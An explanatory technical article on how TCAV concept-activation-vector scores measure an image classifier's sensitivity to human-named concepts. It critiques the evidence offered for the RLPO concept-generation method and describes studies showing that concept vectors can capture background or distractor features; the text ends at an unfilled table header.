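# Testing whether concept-based explanations explain an image classifier's decisions

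## How TCAV tests a concept against an image classifier

A concept-based explanation accounts for an image classifier's decision by naming something people can recognise in pictures, such as the stripes that led a network to label a photograph "zebra". *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), a popular way to quantify such claims. In the original method, a person chooses the concept and collects pictures of it. Newer methods automate this work, sometimes with a text-to-image model, and use TCAV to score the resulting concepts. The classifier may not rely on any of these concepts, even if they look sensible. To understand the experiments that could settle this, one must first know what a TCAV score measures.

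### From pixels to a class score

An image classifier is a function that maps the pixels of an image to a probability for each class on a fixed list. In a neural network, this function is a chain of simpler functions called layers, each applied to the output of the one before. For example, the website of Stanford's computer vision course, CS231n, runs a small network that sorts pictures into ten classes using 17 layers and 7,000 parameters (numbers adjusted during training).

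A layer consists of neurons, each of which computes one number. Typically, a neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products and applies a fixed function to the sum. In an example from Google's *Machine Learning Glossary*, the sum is −2.0, the function turns it into about 0.12, and the next layer receives that value. The neurons' outputs are the layer's activations. For one image, they form a list of numbers, or equivalently a point in a space with one axis per number. This space usually has a very large number of axes. The fifth convolutional layer of VGG-16, a standard image network, has 7 × 7 × 512 = 25,088 activations per image.

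At the end, the network computes one raw number per class, called the logit or class score, and the softmax function converts these scores into probabilities that add up to one. *Visual-TCAV* (De Santis, Campi and colleagues, 2024) describes logits as the raw predictions before the softmax. TCAV uses the class score. A probability would be slightly harder to interpret, since "zebra" can lose probability just because the score for "horse" went up.

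### From example images to a TCAV score

The user chooses a concept, such as "striped", and gathers a set of images that show it. For some concepts, Kim and colleagues used only 30 pictures from a search engine. The concept need not be one of the classifier's classes or be labelled in the training data. The user also gathers a set of random images, runs both sets through the network, and records the activations at a chosen layer *l*.

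The user then trains a linear classifier, a simple model that separates two groups of points with a flat boundary, to tell the activations of the striped images from those of the random ones. The concept activation vector (CAV), written $v$, is the vector of length 1 that is perpendicular to this boundary and points toward the striped side.

Then the user takes an image $x$ of the class under study, a zebra photograph for instance. Write $f_l(x)$ for its activations at layer *l*, and $h_{l,k}$ for the rest of the network, which turns those activations into the score for class *k*. The conceptual sensitivity is

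$$S(x) = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{h_{l,k}(f_l(x) + \epsilon v) - h_{l,k}(f_l(x))}{\epsilon} = \nabla h_{l,k}(f_l(x)) \cdot v$$

The equation measures how fast the class score rises when the activations are moved a tiny distance along the CAV and passed through the remaining layers, with the image's pixels unchanged. The right-hand side gives the same number without moving the activations. It multiplies the gradient (the slope of the class score along each activation) by the CAV, entry by entry, and adds up the results.

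The TCAV score is the share of the class's images for which this number is positive:

$$\text{TCAV} = \frac{\text{number of images } x \text{ in the class with } S(x) > 0}{\text{number of images in the class}}$$

Any set of pictures yields a CAV, even if the pictures have nothing in common, so Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure with fresh random images and keep only scores that differ reliably from 0.5. They also allow pictures of other concepts in place of the random images. A CAV that separates striped textures from dotted and meshed ones has a narrower meaning than one that separates stripes from everything else, and many of their published results, including some for zebras, use the narrower kind.

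TCAV was designed for, and suits, users with little training in machine learning who already suspect something about a trained network and want to check it for a whole class at once, without retraining or altering the network. In tests, "red" mattered for fire engines, as expected, and "female" mattered for aprons, which is the sort of bias an auditor looks for. TCAV was also tested on a network that grades diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4. Aneurysms scored rather high for grade 1, although doctors associate them with a higher grade, and the network often mistook grade 1 for grade 2. A specialist said she would like to tell the model to give aneurysms less weight for grade 1. The TCAV result and the error pattern were measured separately and agree, which is stronger evidence than either alone. A further test used networks trained on captioned images, where the right answer was approximately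 known. TCAV does not find concepts automatically, though the paper mentions this as possible future work.

### A score worked by hand

Suppose a layer has only two activations, $a_1$ and $a_2$. The striped images average (4, 5) and the random images average (1, 1). Both groups have the same spread in every direction, so the linear classifier that separates them has a boundary perpendicular to the line between their averages. The CAV therefore points along the difference between the averages, (3, 4). Dividing this difference by its length, 5, gives the CAV, $v$ = (0.6, 0.8).

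Let the rest of the network compute the zebra score as $h = a_1 + 6a_2 - a_2^2$. Its gradient is $(1,\ 6 - 2a_2)$, and the sensitivity is therefore $S = 0.6 + 0.8(6 - 2a_2)$. Here are four zebra photographs:

| Image | Activations | Class score | Gradient | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | 7 | (1, 4) | 3.8 |
| B | (3, 2) | 11 | (1, 2) | 2.2 |
| C | (1, 3) | 10 | (1, 0) | 0.6 |
| D | (4, 4) | 12 | (1, −2) | −1.0 |

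Three of the four sensitivities are positive, so the TCAV score is 3/4 = 0.75.

Image D has the highest zebra score of the four and lies furthest along the CAV, so the network represents it as the stripiest, yet its sensitivity is negative. Moving it another 0.1 along the CAV lowers its class score from 12 to about 11.89. But removing the stripe direction from D altogether, by setting its component along $v$ to zero, lowers the class score to about −2.5. The toy network relies heavily on that direction for D, but the sensitivity doesn't show this because a derivative only describes the effect of a small step from the image's current position.

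The score also ignores the size of each sensitivity. A's 3.8 and C's 0.6 count the same, and if every sensitivity were a thousand times smaller, the score would still be 0.75. De Santis and colleagues point out that "grass" and "dimples" could get identical scores for the class "golf ball" even if one contributes far more to the prediction. Kim and colleagues note that a different measure could take magnitude into account.

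### Plausible and faithful

A score of 0.75 for stripes on zebras will seem about right to most readers, but their agreement isn't evidence that the score describes the classifier accurately. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) calls an explanation plausible if it convinces humans, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model arrives at its output. The paper is about language models, but the distinction also applies to image classifiers. Its worst case is a judge who reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing account of the reasons, and mistakes that account for the model's reasoning.

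They advise keeping human opinions of the explanation out of any test of faithfulness. People need the explanation because they don't already know how the model works, so they can only report whether it sounds right.

Plausible explanations are not always faithful in practice. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) describes experiments on eight models that answer questions about images and explain their answers in words. The researchers deleted one object from each picture. Some explanations never mentioned the object even though deleting it changed the prediction a lot, and others mentioned it even though deleting it hardly affected the prediction. A faithful explanation can also look implausible. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) reports that a significant share of the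 explanations it found for image classifiers were only partly plausible, because the decisions depended on a mix of relevant and irrelevant concepts. If those explanations are correct, a method that returned only plausible concepts for the same classifiers would omit some of the concepts their decisions depended on.

One response is to build concepts into the network itself. Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025) do this in *FaCT*, arguing that methods applied to a finished network are not always faithful to it. Jacovi and Goldberg would still want such a network tested, since they hold that "inherently interpretable" is a claim that needs evidence like any other. They also doubt that a strict yes-or-no verdict on faithfulness is useful, because every explanation simplifies and a determined critic can always find an input where it fails. They suggest asking instead how faithful an explanation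 is, for which model and on which inputs.

### Four claims in one sentence

"The concept explains the decision" can mean that the layer encodes the concept, that the output is sensitive to it, that the model used it on these images, or that the listed concepts together suffice to account for the output. All four can be true at once, but evidence for one does not establish the others. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) criticize research on language models for the same reason. They sort evidence into three levels, taken from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. From lowest to highest, these are: which things occur together, what changes when someone intervenes, and what would have happened in a particular case had something been different. Evidence at a lower level does not support a claim at a higher one.

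Encoding is the easiest to show. If the linear classifier behind the CAV can sort new images into striped and not striped, the layer contains information about stripes, but the rest of the network may not use it. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) gives a small example. The network takes three numbers *i*, *j* and *k*, and its three hidden units hold *i* + *j*, *i* + *j* + *k*, and *k*. The output weights are 0, 1 and 0. We can read *i* + *j* exactly from the first unit, but changing that unit doesn't affect the output because its weight is 0.

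Trained networks show the same gap. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a vision transformer to count black shapes on a grid. Such a network keeps a separate list of activations for each patch of the image, plus one, the CLS token, that gathers information from the whole image for the final answer. In the middle layers, a linear classifier could read the count from the CLS token with over 90% accuracy, but replacing that token with one from an image with a different count did not change the network's answer. The swap changed the answer only in the final layers. For patches containing shapes, the middle-layer activations gave a poor reading of the count, yet swapping them changed the answer. This is one network tested on artificial images, but *Amnesic Probing* (2020) reports that language models, too, need not use the information that can be read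 from their activations. A failed reading doesn't prove that the information is absent, because the linear classifier may be too simple to find it, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes.

The TCAV score directly addresses the claim of sensitivity, but sources differ on what kind of evidence it provides. *Faithful Action-unit Causal Reasoning for Counterfactually Faithful Emotion Explanations* (2026) calls the sensitivity of CAVs correlational and contrasts it with the effect of intervening on a concept, whereas Kim and colleagues class TCAV among the methods that perturb the network and observe the result. Each description fits a different part of the procedure. Pushing the activations along $v$ is a real, if tiny, intervention, but the link between $v$ and stripes is a correlation in the example images. The result also applies only to the layer tested. In *Explaining Explainability*,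 Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) tested "striped" on ResNet-50, another standard image network, and found a positive influence on "tiger" and "leopard" in a late layer, although earlier layers suggested none.

Whether the network used a concept on a particular image is harder to test, because the answer depends on what the network would have done with that image had the concept been absent. Joshi and colleagues put such claims on the top rung and consider them largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. Image D shows that a network can depend on a concept direction while the sensitivity is negative. A concept can also get a high TCAV score when the network probably isn't using it. Nicolson and colleagues trained a network on artificial images in which the only red shapes were triangles. "Red" got a high score for the class "striped triangles", which isn't defined by colour.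 The network correctly classified all 2,374 test images with striped triangles, so they conclude that it probably wasn't using red. Perfect accuracy shows that the network could classify the images correctly without red, which is slightly weaker than showing that red contributed nothing, but the high score clearly doesn't prove that red contributed.

Sufficiency concerns the whole list. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, warn that ten concepts with high TCAV scores may still leave most of a network's predictions unaccounted for. Their remedy is a completeness score. They reduce each image to numbers that say how close its parts lie to each concept vector, train a small network to rebuild the layer's activations from those numbers alone, and let the original network finish the job:

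$$\text{completeness} = \frac{\text{accuracy from the concepts} - \text{accuracy of guessing}}{\text{accuracy of the full network} - \text{accuracy of guessing}}$$

If the full network is 90% accurate, guessing is 10% accurate and predictions from the concepts are 50% accurate, completeness is (50 − 10)/(90 − 10) = 0.5. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (2022) recommends calculating completeness after TCAV has selected the concepts, and adding concepts if it is low.

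The example that Yeh and colleagues use to motivate the completeness score also shows that TCAV can miss a concept the network depends on. In the example, a network outputs "yes" when exactly one of two equally common concepts is present. One concept alone predicts the output no better than guessing, so its completeness is 0; the two together have a completeness of 1. The output can be written as $c_1 + c_2 - 2c_1c_2$, where each $c$ is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if not. The slope along the first concept is $1 - 2c_2$, which is +1 for "yes" images that contain the first concept and −1 for those that contain the second. Half the sensitivities are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.5, the value that counts as no effect.

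Completeness measures accuracy against the correct labels, but Jacovi and Goldberg would object that an explanation should cover a model's mistakes as much as its successes. A high value also shows only that the concept numbers contain enough information to recover the right answers, and the network may reach those answers in another way.

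## Why a generated concept's own TCAV score is weak evidence

TCAV can only score concepts that someone has thought to test. A user testing a zebra classifier will try stripes and perhaps grass, but the network may depend on something nobody would guess. Concept generators produce concepts to test, so the user doesn't have to guess them. *Explainable Concept Generation through Vision-Language Preference Learning* (Taparia, Sagar and Senanayake, 2025) presents one called RLPO (reinforcement learning-based preference optimization), which trains a text-to-image model to generate images that get high TCAV scores. The paper supports the method with the scores themselves, comparisons between images, a deletion test, two human studies and two case studies. Most of these results would look much the same even if the classifier did not use the concepts.

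### How RLPO searches for a concept

Older automatic methods take their concepts from photographs of the class. ACE cuts the photographs into segments and groups the similar ones. Taparia and colleagues object that such concepts look too much like the class. If the explanation for "zebra" is a patch of zebra, the user still doesn't know whether the stripes, the mane or the legs mattered. By contrast, a text-to-image model can generate images of stripes without a zebra.

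They also offer a theorem: generated concepts overlap with the network's own concepts at least as much as hand-picked or extracted ones do. The proof assumes that the generator can produce every concept the other two sources contain, and the conclusion follows at once. But a generator that can draw anything can also draw all the concepts the network doesn't use, so the search has to tell the two apart. It works like this:

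1. RLPO cuts the class images into patches and puts seven questions about each patch to BLIP, a model that answers questions about pictures. One question is "What is the pattern in the image?" After dropping near-duplicates, RLPO keeps the 20 answers that best match the class images. These are the seed prompts. For zebras they include "stripes", "mud" and "running".
2. A reinforcement-learning agent, a program that learns from rewards, picks a seed prompt. Stable Diffusion v1-5, a text-to-image model, draws ten pictures from it.
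3. RLPO splits the pictures at random into two groups of five and calculates a TCAV score for each group.
4. If neither score exceeds 0.7, RLPO adjusts Stable Diffusion to make pictures like those in the higher-scoring group more likely and pictures like those in the other group less likely. If either score exceeds 0.7, it leaves Stable Diffusion alone.
5. The agent receives a reward and chooses again.

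Step 4 borrows a technique called preference optimization, in which people normally say which of two outputs they prefer. Here the TCAV score takes their place. The reward is

$$r = \xi \cdot \max(\text{TCAV}_1, \text{TCAV}_2)$$

where $\xi$ starts at 0.1 and rises toward 1 as the updates proceed. Suppose "stripes" produces groups that score 0.4 and 0.6 when $\xi$ is 0.2. RLPO adjusts Stable Diffusion toward the group with 0.6, and the agent earns 0.12. If a later pair scores 0.6 and 0.8, the adjusting stops, $\xi$ becomes 1 and the agent earns 0.8. Over many rounds the agent learns which prompts lead to high scores.

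### What the classifier contributes

Taparia and colleagues compared TCAV with two other sources of feedback. In one variant, eight computer science students rated the pictures after each step. In another, GPT-4o rated how well each set explained the class. Neither the students nor GPT-4o had access to the classifier's activations, so they could not tell a network that uses stripes from one that ignores them. TCAV scores depend on the network's activations and gradients, so they can change when the network does. TCAV was also faster, taking 56 seconds against 72 for GPT-4o and about 180 for the students.

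This is a real advantage. A search that never consults the classifier could only find its reasons by luck.

One example suggests that the feedback does steer the pictures. Starting from the seed prompt "zoo" for the class "tiger", Stable Diffusion's pictures looked more like an animal by step 10, had stripes by step 20 and tiger colours by step 30, and finally showed a tiger. GoogLeNet, the image classifier under test, at first labelled the pictures "oxcart" and ended up confidently labelling them "tiger", which would be unlikely if it had no influence on the search.

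The same example shows why RLPO needs a threshold to stop the adjusting. If it goes on long enough, the pictures turn into the class itself, which is the fault Taparia and colleagues find with extracted concepts. The stopping point therefore determines whether the user sees an orange animal, a striped animal or a tiger. Taparia and colleagues regard these stages as levels of abstraction that give insight into what the network prioritises, though they can't yet choose a threshold that yields a particular level. The stages could also just be the intermediate images Stable Diffusion produces as its output changes from a zoo to a tiger.

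RLPO chooses its seed prompts from photographs of the class, before the classifier is involved. "Mud" will seem a sensible concept for zebras simply because zebras often stand in it. When Taparia and colleagues started from gibberish prompts, the search took a very long time to reach anything meaningful and mostly produced random pictures. This suggests that much of what makes the concepts recognisable comes from the prompts rather than the classifier. It would be useful to know the TCAV scores of those random pictures, because high scores would show that the search can reach them without finding a concept.

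### A perfect score after training for a high score

The final TCAV scores are high. Taparia and colleagues compare three RLPO concepts with seven concepts from EAC, Lens and CRAFT, methods that extract concepts from class images. They also measure how much the concept pictures resemble the class images. To do this, they convert each picture into a list of numbers, using CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with text, and ResNet-50. They then compare the lists by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated.

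| Method | Concepts | TCAV score | Similarity to class (CLIP) | Similarity to class (ResNet-50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAC | 1 | 1.0 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Lens | 3 | 1.0 each | 0.69–0.77 | 0.42–0.50 |
| CRAFT | 3 | 1.0 each | 0.72–0.76 | 0.44–0.57 |
| RLPO | 3 | 1.0 each | 0.49–0.52 | 0.02–0.04 |

RLPO keeps changing its pictures until their TCAV score is high, so a high score at the end mainly shows that the search succeeded. Using that score as evidence for the concept is circular. This matters because a concept can score high even if the network doesn't use it. In Nicolson and colleagues' triangle experiment, "red" got a high score although the network probably wasn't using it. A search for high scores will find such concepts along with those the network does use, because the reward doesn't distinguish them. Searching through many candidates also makes it more likely that some will score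 high by chance.

Two other results have the same weakness. Taparia and colleagues report that the agent's cumulative reward rises steadily for every network, but the reward is never negative, so the cumulative reward can't fall. They also prove that the reward grows as the search approaches the threshold, but they assume in the proof that the TCAV score rises along the way.

All ten concepts in the table have the maximum TCAV score of 1.0, so we can't use the score to rank them or to conclude that RLPO's concepts matter more than the others. Taparia and colleagues use the table mainly to argue that RLPO's concepts are novel, and they don't claim that RLPO beats the other methods on TCAV.

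For some layers, the score of a single CAV can only be 0 or 1. Taparia and colleagues tested InceptionV3 at its last block of layers, after which the network only averages the activations and takes a weighted sum. The class score is then $h = w \cdot a + b$, where $a$ is the activations and $w$ and $b$ are fixed. The gradient is $w$ for every image, so the conceptual sensitivity is always $w \cdot v$. Either all the class's images count as positive or none do, and a direction chosen at random would score 1.0 half the time.

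In their own results for the same point in ResNet-50, the concept "dots" had an average score of 0.60 over five runs, with a standard deviation of 0.54. Three scores of 1 and two scores of 0 would give the same average and a standard deviation of 0.55. The two transformers they tested have the same problem, because TCAV was measured at the final layer of each. Intermediate scores for these networks, such as 0.8, are presumably averages over several CAVs. Most of their results are for GoogLeNet, which they tested at an earlier layer, where a single CAV can get an intermediate score.

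Because the scores varied so much between runs, the usual linear classifier was replaced with logistic regression, a closely related method. The standard deviation then dropped to 0.00 in every case. For "dots" in ResNet-50, the average score also dropped, from 0.60 to 0.00. The new scores are more repeatable, but not necessarily correct.

Even random pictures can get a perfect TCAV score. If a linear classifier separates dotted pictures from random ones, the vector pointing toward the random pictures is the exact opposite of the vector pointing toward the dots, so an image with a positive sensitivity to one has a negative sensitivity to the other. At the GoogLeNet layer used for RLPO, "dots" scored 0.00, so the random pictures scored 1.00. They got that score because moving the activations toward the dots lowered the class score, not because the network classified images by their randomness.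 RLPO scores its concepts against random pictures, so a score of 1.0 may depend partly on which random pictures it used.

### Distance from the class, and consistency

The table's similarity columns support one of the paper's claims, that RLPO's pictures look much less like the class images than the extracted concepts do. But this would also be true if the classifier ignored RLPO's pictures. Pictures of teapots, for example, would also look unlike zebras. A concept that is far from the class images is more informative if the network uses it, but the distance is not evidence that the network does.

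Taparia and colleagues also ran the zebra search three times and compared the pictures using CLIP. Pictures from the same seed prompt had an average similarity of 0.99 across runs, while pairs of different prompts, such as "stripes" and "running", had similarities between 0.67 and 0.73. RLPO's results are therefore repeatable, which is necessary for a useful method. But a text-to-image model given the word "mud" three times will produce similar pictures each time, whatever classifier is being tested. A better test would be to run the same prompts on two classifiers known to rely on different things and check whether the pictures differ.

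### Deleting the region that looks like the concept

Unlike scores and similarities, the deletion test alters the photographs and measures what happens. To decide what to delete, Taparia and colleagues use CLIPSeg, a separate model that marks the parts of a photograph that look like the concept pictures. CLIPSeg marks the zebra for "stripes", the trees behind it for "running", and the grass and soil for "mud". They then delete the marked region bit by bit.

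CLIPSeg locates the concept without using the classifier, so its heat map, which shows where the photograph resembles the generated pictures, would be the same for a classifier that had never learned about stripes. The deletion also removes everything else in the region, which for "stripes" means the animal's head, legs and outline. A classifier that recognised zebras entirely by their shape would therefore do badly on these photographs too.

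Another problem is that the result summarises each deletion by the area under a curve, and the meaning of a large area depends on what the curve plots. If it plots accuracy, a smaller area means the concept matters more, because accuracy fell faster without it. For example, if deleting one concept takes accuracy from 0.9 to 0.4 to 0.1, the area over those two steps is 0.9. If deleting a less important concept takes it from 0.9 to 0.8 to 0.7, the area is 1.6.

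In a workshop version of the paper, Taparia and colleagues label the vertical axis "Average Accuracy Score" and give areas of 1.265, 2.525 and 2.905 for the three zebra concepts. They rank the concepts' importance by area, from "stripes" (largest) to "mud" (smallest). But if the axis label is right, accuracy stayed highest as "stripes" was removed, and the order should be reversed. A caption to further deletion curves in their appendix says lower areas are better, which is the usual view. But the appendix also describes the method as removing parts of the input that are not crucial, which would make high accuracy a good sign.

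This may just be a mistake in the text or a label. The test should keep us from judging an explanation by its plausibility, so we can't prefer the reading that puts stripes first just because mud seems unlikely to matter more to a zebra classifier than the zebra does. The areas can't support either order until someone establishes what the curve shows and which area belongs to which concept.

### Concepts that people don't recognise

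Taparia and colleagues also ran a survey to show that RLPO finds concepts people would not think of. They showed each of 50 people ten class images, each with one concept from RLPO and one that an older method had extracted from class images. For each image, participants could choose one, both or neither of the concepts as a possible reason for the network's classification.

Laypeople chose the extracted concept about 93% of the time and the RLPO concept about 8% of the time. Experts, who were computer science graduates familiar with explainability, chose them about 90% and 35% of the time. The paper defines the "exploration gap" as one minus accuracy, and for RLPO's concepts it was 91.54% among laypeople and 65.45% among experts. The paper concludes that most people can identify only a small part of what the network has learned.

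The exploration gap counts every failure to choose an RLPO concept as an error, even though the survey's instructions told participants that there was no one correct answer. This assumes that the network uses the concept, which is the claim being tested. A large gap would be expected whether RLPO discovered an unfamiliar concept that the network uses or participants rightly rejected an artefact of the search, so it doesn't favour either explanation. Random pictures would probably produce a large gap as well.

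The same question applies to individual concepts. For InceptionV3's class "lionfish", the seed prompts "zebra" and "ship" both scored 1.000. A lionfish is striped, so "zebra" could be a real discovery. "Ship" is harder to explain. The network may associate ships with the sea, or the score may be meaningless. For "basketball", the prompts "background" and "banner" scored 1.000 and "basket" only 0.600. A network might well recognise basketball by the arena, but we can't tell from TCAV alone whether this one does.

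Astolfi, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Evaluating Zero-Shot Image Generation in Concept-based Explainability*, warn that concept pictures from text-to-image models may contain visual flaws and often lack the variety of real ones, which can bias the explanations. They propose computing one CAV from generated pictures of a concept and another from real photographs of it, then checking how closely the two agree. This works for a concept like "striped" but is harder to apply to RLPO, because once the search has changed what Stable Diffusion draws for "running", nobody knows which real photographs to compare the pictures with.

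Taparia and colleagues acknowledge that the seed prompts and the text-to-image model's biases influence the results. They add that RLPO might produce non-medical pictures for a medical classifier if the network responds to them, which they see as a side effect of revealing what the network has learned. But if a hospital's classifier receives only scans, something that never appears in a scan can't be the reason for its decisions there, even if the network would respond strongly to it.

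A study with 19 machine learning engineers has the same problem as the survey. The engineers saw RLPO's zebra concepts and chose the ones they thought relevant for GoogLeNet, without knowing that the study treated all of them as relevant. Everyone chose "stripes", some chose "mud" and most left out "running". The engineers then saw which parts of a photograph CLIPSeg had matched to each concept. Eighteen agreed that the explanation helped them understand the network better, and 16 that it gave them new insights.

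These answers show that engineers find the explanations convincing and interesting. They had no independent information about GoogLeNet, so they would probably have answered much the same way if "running" had been an artefact. A false explanation can seem like a new insight, especially if it is surprising.

### Changing the classifier, and a known bias

In the two case studies, the classifier has more influence on the outcome. For "tiger", GoogLeNet's scores were 0.66 for both "orange black and white" and "orange and black", and 0.62 for "blurry image", all slightly below the usual threshold of 0.7. CLIPSeg matched the two colour concepts to the tiger and "blurry image" to the background. Taparia and colleagues conclude in their conference slides that the network gives foreground and background equal importance. The scores don't quite support this, because they don't measure the size of each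 sensitivity.

GoogLeNet was then trained further on 100 tiger pictures to make it rely on the tiger. A separate text-to-image model generated the pictures based on the colour concepts. When RLPO was run again, both colour concepts scored 1.0 and "whiskers" appeared as a new concept. Accuracy stayed about the same, at 65.6%.

The scores moved in the direction the authors intended, which is some evidence that they reflect a property of the network. But training on pictures of orange and black tigers would probably raise those scores whether or not the original network had relied on the colours, so the result does little to confirm the original explanation. The authors also conclude that the network now looks only at the tiger and not at the background, but higher scores for the colours don't show this. A more direct test would compare the network's accuracy on pictures of tigers in unfamiliar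 places before and after the extra training.

In the other case study, the researchers trained ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, to distinguish blonde from non-blonde people in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. Earlier research had found gender bias in this task, so they could check their result against outside evidence. They added gender to the seed prompts, and "female face" got a higher score for "blonde" than "male face" did, which agrees with the known bias. This is probably the best evidence in the paper, because the result could have come out the other way. It is weaker evidence that RLPO can find a bias by itself, since the researchers already suspected this one and wrote prompts to look for it.

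A classifier that used only hair could give the same result, though, if Stable Diffusion tends to draw women with longer or blonder hair than men. There is some reason to suspect this, because Stable Diffusion began to draw men with long blond hair as the search continued from "male face". The search had found a feature that a hair-colour classifier should respond to, but the pictures were no longer a good test of maleness. Hair may also explain the high score of the "female face" pictures. Comparing dark-haired women with dark-haired men whose hair is the same length would help to separate the effect of gender from that of hair.

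## Whether the concept vector represents the named concept

The possible confusion of gender with hair in the CelebA pictures is one case of a problem that affects every CAV to some degree. The linear classifier can use any difference between the two sets of images to separate them, including background, colour, lighting and whether the pictures are photographs or drawings, so a vector that the user calls "striped" may also represent those differences.

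Many different directions can separate the concept images from the other images. A layer can have tens of thousands of activations, while the user supplies perhaps a hundred images, and a flat boundary can almost always separate so few points in so large a space. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained linear classifiers for 148 object concepts, such as "horse" and "car", on 100 images each, and all of them sorted their training images perfectly.

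### Stripes or close-ups

Suppose all the striped pictures are close-ups of fabric and wallpaper, while the random pictures show ordinary scenes from further away. The layer has two activations, $a_1$, which responds to stripes, and $a_2$, which responds to close-ups. The activations average (1, 3) on the striped pictures and (0, 0) on the random ones, with the same spread in every direction, so the CAV points along the difference between the averages. Scaled to length 1, the CAV is $v$ = (0.32, 0.95), so it points mostly in the close-up direction.

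Suppose two networks share this layer. The first computes its zebra score as $a_2$. Its conceptual sensitivity is 0.95 for every image, so "striped" gets a TCAV score of 1 even though stripes don't affect the zebra score. The second computes its zebra score as $a_1 - a_2$, which rises with stripes and falls with close-ups, because people mostly photograph zebras from a distance. Its sensitivity is 0.32 − 0.95 = −0.63, so "striped" gets a TCAV score of 0 even though stripes raise the zebra score.

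Testing the linear classifier on new pictures from the same source wouldn't reveal the error, because those would be close-ups too. Testing it on distant striped objects or close-ups of plain ones would. A distant striped awning at (1, 0) falls on the "not striped" side of the boundary, and a close-up of plain cloth at (0, 3) falls on the "striped" side. If the user replaces the random pictures with plain close-ups, the difference between the averages becomes (1, 0), and the sensitivities take their correct values of 0 for the first network and 1 for the second.

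### Horse vectors trained without horses

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues wanted to know how far this happens with real images. They used ResNet-50 and a collection of labelled photographs, and built deliberately misaligned vectors in three steps:

1. Train an ordinary CAV for "horse" on 50 images with horses and 50 without.
2. Run its linear classifier on more images without horses, and keep 50 that it wrongly labels "horse".
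3. Train a second linear classifier to separate these false positives from ordinary images without horses.

None of the pictures in step 3 contains a horse. The resulting vectors still correctly classified new images as having or lacking the real concept 74% of the time, on average over the 148 concepts. Ordinary CAVs were right 81% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. The average cosine similarity between the two kinds of vector was 0.62, compared with 0.44 between the ordinary CAVs for "sink" and "toilet", two objects that tend to appear in the same rooms.

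Some of that similarity is expected, because the false positives are by definition images on the "horse" side of the first boundary. A false positive might also show a cow, which resembles a horse, so the second vector could still partly represent horses. The 0.62 therefore doesn't cleanly measure how much of a CAV is background. The accuracy result is harder to dismiss. Researchers commonly cite a CAV's accuracy as evidence of its quality, yet a vector trained without any examples of the concept came within seven points of the horse CAV's accuracy.

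Visualisations suggest what the vectors had picked up. The researchers generated images that push the activations as far as possible along each vector, and for "car" the results seemed to contain vegetation and stretches of road. They then removed the component that the ordinary vector shared with the misaligned one:

$$v_{\text{cured}} = v - (v_{\text{fp}} \cdot v)\, v_{\text{fp}}$$

Here $v_{\text{fp}}$ is the vector trained on false positives. The vegetation and road became much less prominent. For "building", maps of the image regions the vector relied on often highlighted the upper corners, perhaps because sky there suggests the picture was taken outdoors.

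Ordinary CAVs do contain some of the intended concept, though. In the same study, the concept "dog" had TCAV scores of about 0.7 for dog breeds and close to 0.5 for most other ImageNet classes. This held for every type of vector tested, although in several late layers the dog breeds didn't stand out from the other classes.

### Pattern-based vectors

The linear classifier can also produce a concept vector that points in the wrong direction, even when the two sets of images differ only in the concept. *Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) attributes this to distractors, which are anything in the activations unrelated to the concept label. The classifier gives weight to distractors if that helps it separate the two sets.

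Suppose $a_1$ responds to stripes plus brightness, while $a_2$ responds to brightness alone, and both sets of pictures vary equally in brightness. The classifier can subtract $a_2$ from $a_1$ to cancel the brightness and isolate the stripes. Its vector is then (0.71, −0.71), although adding stripes to a picture changes only $a_1$. If the class score is $a_1 + a_2$, adding stripes raises it, but the conceptual sensitivity along this vector is 0.71 − 0.71 = 0.

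Pahde and colleagues replace the classifier with a separate calculation for each activation, which measures how much that activation changes with the concept label:

$$v_{\text{pat}} = \frac{\text{cov}(a, t)}{\text{var}(t)} \propto \mu^+ - \mu^-$$

Here $a$ stands for the activations, $t$ is +1 for images with the concept and −1 for the rest, and $\mu^+$ and $\mu^-$ are the average activations of the two groups. With two groups, the formula gives a vector in the same direction as the difference between the averages, though its length may differ. Brightness has the same average in both groups, so its component is 0. The vector is therefore (1, 0), and the sensitivity is 1.

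To test this on real networks, they needed the true concept direction, which they found by making pairs of images that differed only in the concept, such as a skin photograph with and without an added timestamp, and taking the difference in activations. Pattern-based vectors lay closer to this direction than ordinary CAVs did in all 13 convolutional layers of VGG-16, on three sets of images. Ordinary CAVs were better at sorting images by whether they contained the concept, which is what a linear classifier is trained to do.

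Another test used TCAV scores for artificial birds whose class depended on a single body part. Pattern-based vectors gave scores of 0 or 1 in all three networks tested, while ordinary CAVs did so in only one. The scores were judged by their distance from 0.5, so 0 counted as much as 1. The result therefore shows that the body part's influence was detected, but not that the scores were right about whether it made the class more or less likely.

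None of this solves the close-up problem. Averaging removes a distractor only if it is equally common in both groups, and the close-ups were all in one group. The misleading vector in that example was already the difference between the averages.

### Moving the object to a new background

To detect this kind of error, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues propose three measures in place of ordinary accuracy. Hard accuracy is the linear classifier's accuracy on test images whose backgrounds have been replaced with random ones that don't contain the concept. The segmentation score is the share of the positive evidence for the concept that comes from the part of the image containing the object. Augmentation robustness measures how little the image's position along the vector changes when the image is flipped, converted to greyscale, made noisy or given a different background.

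One study compared several kinds of concept vector, including pattern-based ones and ones trained to match the outline of the object. It also included a pooled version of each, which has the same weights at every position in the image.

| Vector | Accuracy | Hard accuracy | Segmentation score |
|---|---|---|---|
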